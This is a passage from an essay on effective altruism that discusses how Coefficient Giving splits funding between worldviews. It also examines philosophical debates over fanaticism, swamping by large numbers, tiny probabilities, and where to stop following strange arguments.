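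Chappell proposed keeping roughly the same causes but justifying them differently. Animal welfare would belong to a bucket for reducing suffering, and existential risk to one for long shots with very high stakes. Global health would belong to a bucket for reliably increasing what humanity can do, on the grounds that a child saved from malaria may grow up to be a healthy worker who helps others. Disagreement over the buckets would then be mostly about how far to trust speculative estimates and how much good human lives do indirectly.

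A commenter objected that this would change which grants a funder makes, as well as how it labels them. A funder trying to build capacity might favour people who are likely to contribute more than the very poorest would, spend more on education, and treat higher birth rates as a substitute for saving infants. Chappell replied that helping people in poor countries is so much cheaper that it would probably still be the better choice, and that preventing infant deaths is a very cheap way to build capacity. Even if he is right about the costs, his version makes the case for saving a poor child depend on what the child will later do for others. Many people who give to global health would reject that, because they want to save the child for the child's own sake.

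Coefficient Giving has since changed its list and now names four worldviews, covering global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and animals. It describes the first mainly as preferring evidence, feedback and measurable gains. This description is closer to Chappell's distinction between reliable work and long shots than the old near-termist label was.

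### Where the money has gone

In 2018 Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least 50% of its available capital for longtermist giving and about 10% for straightforward charity. It also planned at least $50 million a year each for policy work and scientific research over about five years. These categories could overlap, since research on pandemics might count as both science and longtermism. Staff would compare their preferred allocations, but the funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision. For 2017 the straightforward charity plan led to $75 million for GiveWell's top charities. By 2021 Open Philanthropy was moving from a few large worldviews towards 10 or 20 buckets, which it judged partly on intangible benefits.

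Coefficient Giving still has no precise formula for dividing money between worldviews. It generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, which is closest to the second of Cotra's options. Alexander Berger wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it tries to equalise the value of the last dollar within causes and "sometimes across" them. He added that it still faces some zero-sum choices between worldviews.

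Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025. Its technical AI safety team gave $157 million of that, up from $46 million the year before. Across the wider field of technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, it committed $168 million in 2024, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and it has given substantially more since. Outsiders can't easily work out the current split between worldviews. A commenter in the forum thread *Eric Dalva's quick takes* noted that Coefficient Giving now features only selected grants on its individual fund pages.

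The largest recent commitments have gone to global health. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it was raising that year's allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). On 30 November, it added $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria (Reid, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, 2026). The three-year total is $4.5 billion, and the 2026 portion alone is nearly as much as Coefficient Giving directed to all causes in 2025.

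Coefficient Giving made this increase mainly because of timing, not because near-termists won the argument over worldviews. It expected Good Ventures and other donors to give much more in future, and thought that health funders do the most good by spreading their spending more evenly over time, so it moved some forward. It also expected that AI, if managed safely, could make the world so rich that global health would need less money later. To spend faster, it halved the good it required from each dollar, so a health grant can now qualify if it saves a year of healthy life for $100. Berger also saw the GiveWell grants as a modestly valuable extra form of worldview diversification, because they were safer and better supported by evidence than most of Coefficient Giving's policy and research grants. Otis Reid, who leads its global health and wellbeing work, thought the comparison of returns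 already accounted for that.

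## Finding a stopping point that can be defended

A funder can split its budget between worldviews without explaining why it follows one strange argument and ignores the next. Peter McLaughlin argued in 2022 that nobody can explain this consistently. In his view, each new stop follows from premises that passengers accepted when they boarded, that we should weigh everyone's interests impartially and add them up. That claim is too strong for the stops Cotra described, because putting the far future first requires a further premise, such as the total view. But someone who rejects the total view still has to deal with the huge number of farm animals, and McLaughlin also had a more general argument about how large numbers affect a moral theory.

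### How scale swamps other values

He took the argument from the economist Tyler Cowen, who showed in *What do we learn from the repugnant conclusion?* (1996) that no moral theory can meet four conditions at once. The repugnant conclusion is that a big enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are wonderful. Roughly as McLaughlin explains them, the conditions are:

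- Universal domain: the theory can compare any two options.
- Value of total utility: more total wellbeing makes an outcome better, other things being equal.
- Value pluralism: other things matter too, and enough that extra wellbeing can't always outweigh them.
- Nonvanishing value: extra wellbeing never fades to practically nothing, however much of it there already is.

Suppose world A has freedom, friendship and justice, worth 100 points in total, and world B has none of them but gains happy people one at a time. If each person adds one point, B overtakes A with the 101st person, and making A's advantages worth a trillion points only delays this. If the first person adds one point and each later person adds half as much as the one before, B never reaches 2 points and A always stays ahead. But then the 31st person counts for less than a billionth of the first, which nobody who cares about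 scale can accept.

With a gentler decline, where the second person adds 1/2 a point, the third 1/3, the fourth 1/4 and so on, B still passes 100 points after about 1.5 × 10^43 people. At 10^29 lives per second, Bostrom's figure for minds on computers, reaching that number would take about five million years.

McLaughlin would give up universal domain. He was more than 60% confident in something like the view that some values are too different to rank against each other, so past a certain point a person has to use judgement. In an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill, Cowen similarly suggested that utilitarian reasoning works for mid-sized questions, such as rent control and tariffs, but not for infinite worlds or the whole of nature. MacAskill thought moral reasoning should be more ambitious than that.

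The drawback is that the theory gives no guidance where a funder most wants it. It can still rank saving 1,000 people above saving 100, but it may not be able to rank saving 1,000 people now against slightly raising the chance of a settled supercluster, and the funder still has to decide where the money goes. McLaughlin accepted that no principle determines where to draw the line, though he thought it perfectly principled to insist on having one. One reader asked why principles need to cover every situation if they work in most of the ones donors face. That seems a fair defence of stopping somewhere, but it can't show a longtermist that they have gone too far.

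### The case for staying on

The other way to be consistent is to accept the swamping. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, argues that people should, at least where the swamping comes from tiny chances of enormous goods. Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that, for any finite good you could have for certain and any probability above zero, however small, there is a larger finite good such that having that probability of getting it, and nothing otherwise, is better than the certain good. For example, someone who maximises expected value would choose a one in a trillion chance of saving more than 10^15 people over saving 1,000 people for certain.

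Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two ways to spend $2,000. Spending it on bednets will certainly save one life. Spending it on research into positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future, has a minuscule chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Most people would choose the bednets, and he admits that he shares this intuition.

He gives that intuition little weight, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. If people treat 1% as zero, we probably can't learn much from their reaction to a chance of one in a trillion.

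Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism has a consequence far more absurd than fanaticism itself. Suppose you think that a one in a billion chance of saving a vast number of people is no better than saving one person for certain. On the total view, the value of the world depends on everything that has ever happened, including how well people lived in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago. If you are uncertain enough about that, saving one life barely changes the chance that the world's value reaches any particular total. The long shot can then give at least as good a chance of reaching every possible total, and a better chance of reaching some. Hardly anyone denies that such an option is better, so you would have to prefer the long shot. Yet you also know that if archaeologists settled how people had lived there, you would stop thinking the long shot better, whatever they found.

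The example needs a very unusual kind of uncertainty. With the distribution Wilkinson uses, the spread must be at least the value of the safe option divided by the probability of the long shot, here a billion lives, and even more extreme values must remain fairly likely. Uncertainty about one Bronze Age civilisation can't plausibly meet these conditions. Wilkinson therefore cites an argument by the philosopher Christian Tarsney that uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets has roughly the right distribution, and that it is enough for many long shots with chances of one in a billion or better. If Tarsney is right, people who reject fanaticism will often have to take such long shots anyway.

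Bradley Monton, another philosopher, objects that we live only once and make too few choices for long shots to succeed. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral choices, so if they all take long shots with high expected value, some will succeed. This is a good reply for a field full of independent research projects, but it doesn't work for gambles that risk the whole world, because after one loss nobody could try again.

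### The price of refusing a trade

Anyone who rejects fanaticism has to say where they would stop. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard this is with a story in which you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Each swap therefore raises the expected number of years by a factor of 9.99. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years with about 2 chances in 10^22 of getting them, and you die that night.

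Each trade looked good, but the series was a disaster. You could avoid it by refusing any trade that lowers your chance below 50%. You would then turn down the 693rd trade, which multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers your chance from 50.04% to 49.99%. Refusing that trade after accepting the 692 before it would be hard to explain.

Stopping there may not seem much of a sacrifice, since you would still have an even chance of 10^692 years. Beckstead and Thomas agree that extra years of one person's life might eventually lose their value, though they doubt it. They find it much less plausible that saving extra lives would lose its value, and they give an example in which refusing is harder to defend. A machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. You can adjust it to have a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. That is clearly an improvement, and so is the next adjustment,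 which raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 adjustments, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who thinks no payoff could justify lowering the chance of success from 10% to 9.9% has to reject one of these adjustments. That means giving up a tenfold gain to save one more person in a case that is 99 times less likely.

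Capping the value of good outcomes also means that the world may already be close to the cap if enough wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would then do almost no good. A rule that ignores chances below some threshold avoids this, but it still recommends long shots just above the threshold that look equally foolish.

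Accepting every trade has a problem too. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite good beats any certain good, then a tiny chance of an infinite good does as well. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost certain, correctly, that infinite value is impossible. These descendants could build a utopia, but if they reason this way, they will probably spend nearly all their resources looking for a way to produce infinite value instead. The remaining option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but deny that the last is better than the first. That gives up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give it up, though they think their paradox is a fair reason to take that option more seriously.

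People who are unsure which of these views is right still have to take the long shots if they treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, maximise expected utility, and give fanaticism even a one-in-a-million credence. Their overall scale of value is a weighted sum of the scales used by the theories they consider possible. If any scale with positive weight has no upper limit, the sum has no upper limit either.

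### Declining to follow the argument

Some people refuse to make a choice like this. Scott Alexander describes the dilemma about animals in his Slate Star Codex post *A Series Of Unprincipled Exceptions* (2015). If a thousand chickens matter as much as one human, the suffering of chickens alone is probably within a factor of ten of all human suffering. Only a remarkably precise weight would make animals one moderately important cause among others. With nearly any other weight, they either count for nothing or outweigh everything else.

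Alexander's response was to "safeword out" of the whole line of reasoning for the sake of his sanity, as Chappell (2026) recounts in *The train to crazy town*. Chappell thinks this was a pretty good response and tries to give it a principled basis. He begins by separating belief from action. His students reason worst about charity and eating meat, where they feel they must defend what they already do. He would rather they admitted that an argument may be right and put it on a moral to-do list.

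For people who do want to act, Chappell recommends different remedies for two dangers. To prevent swamping, he would divide resources among worldviews roughly by credence instead of maximising expected choiceworthiness. This avoids Cowen's result because it doesn't require a single ranking of all the options, so Chappell too in effect gives up universal domain.

The other danger is that an argument will lead someone to do something terrible. Chappell's example is a prominent longtermist who said he would accept a gamble with a 51% chance of doubling the world and all its value and a 49% chance of destroying it. Chappell doesn't name him, but the description fits Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and went to prison for misusing customers' deposits. Each round of the gamble multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is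 about 1.22 worlds, but the chance that the world survives is 0.51^10, or about 0.1%.

Chappell would leave this sort of reasoning in the philosophy seminar, along with arguments for stealing to give, assassination and putting people into machines that feed them pleasant experiences. He does not claim to refute these arguments, but he thinks people who calculate that breaking an important moral rule will do more good are usually wrong and can't tell whether their own case is an exception. Suppose one such calculation in ten is correct and acting on it does 10 units of good, while acting on each of the other nine does 5 units of harm. The average result is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, so someone who can't tell which case they are in should keep to the rule.

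He therefore accepts strange arguments as reasons to support new causes, but not as reasons to drop safeguards. If shrimp turn out not to be conscious, a funder that gave 2% of its budget to shrimp welfare has wasted that 2%. If a fraud or a gamble with the world goes wrong, the loss may be far larger and impossible to undo. Ignoring strange causes is risky too, because some of them may concern real moral disasters. For the dangerous cases, Chappell suggests asking whether common sense would recognise an exception, as it does for lying to a murderer about where the victim is hiding.

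The safeguard works only if people don't redo the calculation whenever the stakes rise. In the doubling gamble, overestimating the chance of winning by just over one percentage point is enough to make the bet a bad one, so it makes sense to distrust the estimate. If the prize were a world a thousand times as good, a chance of just over 0.1% would be enough to make the bet a good one, and ordinary doubts about the estimate would no longer settle the matter. Chappell makes a similar point against relying on deontology, the view that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results, since most deontologists allow exceptions when enough is at stake. His own solution is a firm belief, which he calls empirical, that fraud and violence backfire. It works as long as people treat it as a reason to follow the rule and don't multiply their remaining doubt by an enormous prize.

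Chappell concedes that his way of dividing resources is partly arbitrary and calls this a real drawback. He divides them by credibility alone because he isn't sure how to take the stakes into account without bringing swamping back. He also has no algorithm for deciding which speculative claims are credible enough to deserve a share. He admits that part of his motivation may be unwillingness to follow an argument to a conclusion that seems too crazy.

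### Strangeness as evidence

That unwillingness could still be reasonable if strangeness is a sign of error. Chappell thinks it sometimes is, because gut reactions can contain information that is hard to put into a model. People are also bad at finding the flaw in a plausible argument, so anyone who accepts every conclusion they can't refute can be misled by cleverer people. But people once accepted slavery as common sense, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if ours were the first generation to get everything right. Karnofsky made a similar case in *Future-proof ethics*, on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that anyone who wants to be ahead of conventional morality probably has to apply general principles consistently instead of trusting a fresh intuition in each case. He also found this uncomfortable and had reservations about the results.

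How much strangeness should count against a conclusion depends on how often true conclusions also seem strange. Suppose 90% of false conclusions in some area seem strange, and so do 30% of true ones. Someone who starts out undecided and then finds the conclusion strange should lower their credence from 50% to 25%. If they divide their money among causes in proportion to credence, the cause that the conclusion supports loses half its share. If they maximise expected value, strangeness alone can't give them a reason to stop, because halving a figure that is 10 billion times larger than the alternative still leaves it 5 billion times larger.

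It also deserves more weight in some areas than in others. People have long experience of what happens when someone lies, steals or kills for a supposedly greater good, and their intuitions about it have had a chance to improve. Nobody has comparable experience of 10^40 lives or one-in-a-trillion chances. This fits Chappell's distinction between weird causes and actions that seem atrocious, because he treats only the seeming atrocity as a warning. By that standard, someone can't dismiss shrimp welfare or the far future just because they sound odd.

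### Earning a probability

A strange cause still has to be credible before it gets any money. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks longtermists often skip this step. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, he criticised what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. In this gambit, a critic says there is too little evidence for some claim about the future, and a longtermist replies that even a 1% chance that the claim is true is enough, without giving any new evidence for the 1%.

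Thorstad's main example is the "time of perils" hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. He says the versions behind the largest estimates often claim that risk is perhaps 10–20% this century, will drop by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million or even a billion years. He doesn't think it's obvious that this combination deserves a probability anywhere near 1%, or even one in 100,000. Anyone can invent high-stakes possibilities, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, which Thorstad would readily give a probability below 10^-100. Most such stories must have tiny probabilities, because at most 100 mutually exclusive ones can have a 1% chance each.

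He adds that the gambit weakens the longtermist case more each time it is repeated. If a longtermist grant looks 10 billion times as good as the alternative but depends on five separate claims, each with a 1% chance of being true, its advantage is gone, because 0.01^5 is one in 10 billion. Longtermists who start with a larger ratio can rely on more of these claims, but not an unlimited number.

Chappell, whose work Thorstad had quoted as an example, replied in the comments that he had been making a point about how expected value works. In an earlier paper, Thorstad had called the arguments for the time of perils "inconclusive" and the hypothesis probably false. Chappell pointed out that a hypothesis can be probably false and still justify a great deal of spending, just as people insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. He said Thorstad would have to show that the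 probability is negligible to defeat the longtermist argument. Chappell also objected to treating one side's starting assumptions as the default and putting the whole burden of proof on the other. He found some of Thorstad's assumptions extreme, including what he took to be Thorstad's confidence that nobody will settle other star systems in the next 2,000 years.

Chappell is right that "probably false" isn't enough, but this doesn't make 1% a reasonable estimate, as Thorstad correctly says. The carols are also a poor comparison. As David Mathers noted in the same discussion, the time of perils is a much less specific idea, and many people may work towards it because humans generally don't want humanity to die out. That is the kind of evidence Thorstad asked for, though it supports a fall in risk better than it supports a billion years of safety.

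The dispute matters most to a funder that divides its money in proportion to its credences, as Chappell recommends. A funder with $1 billion would give the longtermist cause $10 million if it set the probability at 1%, but $10,000 if it set it at one in 100,000.
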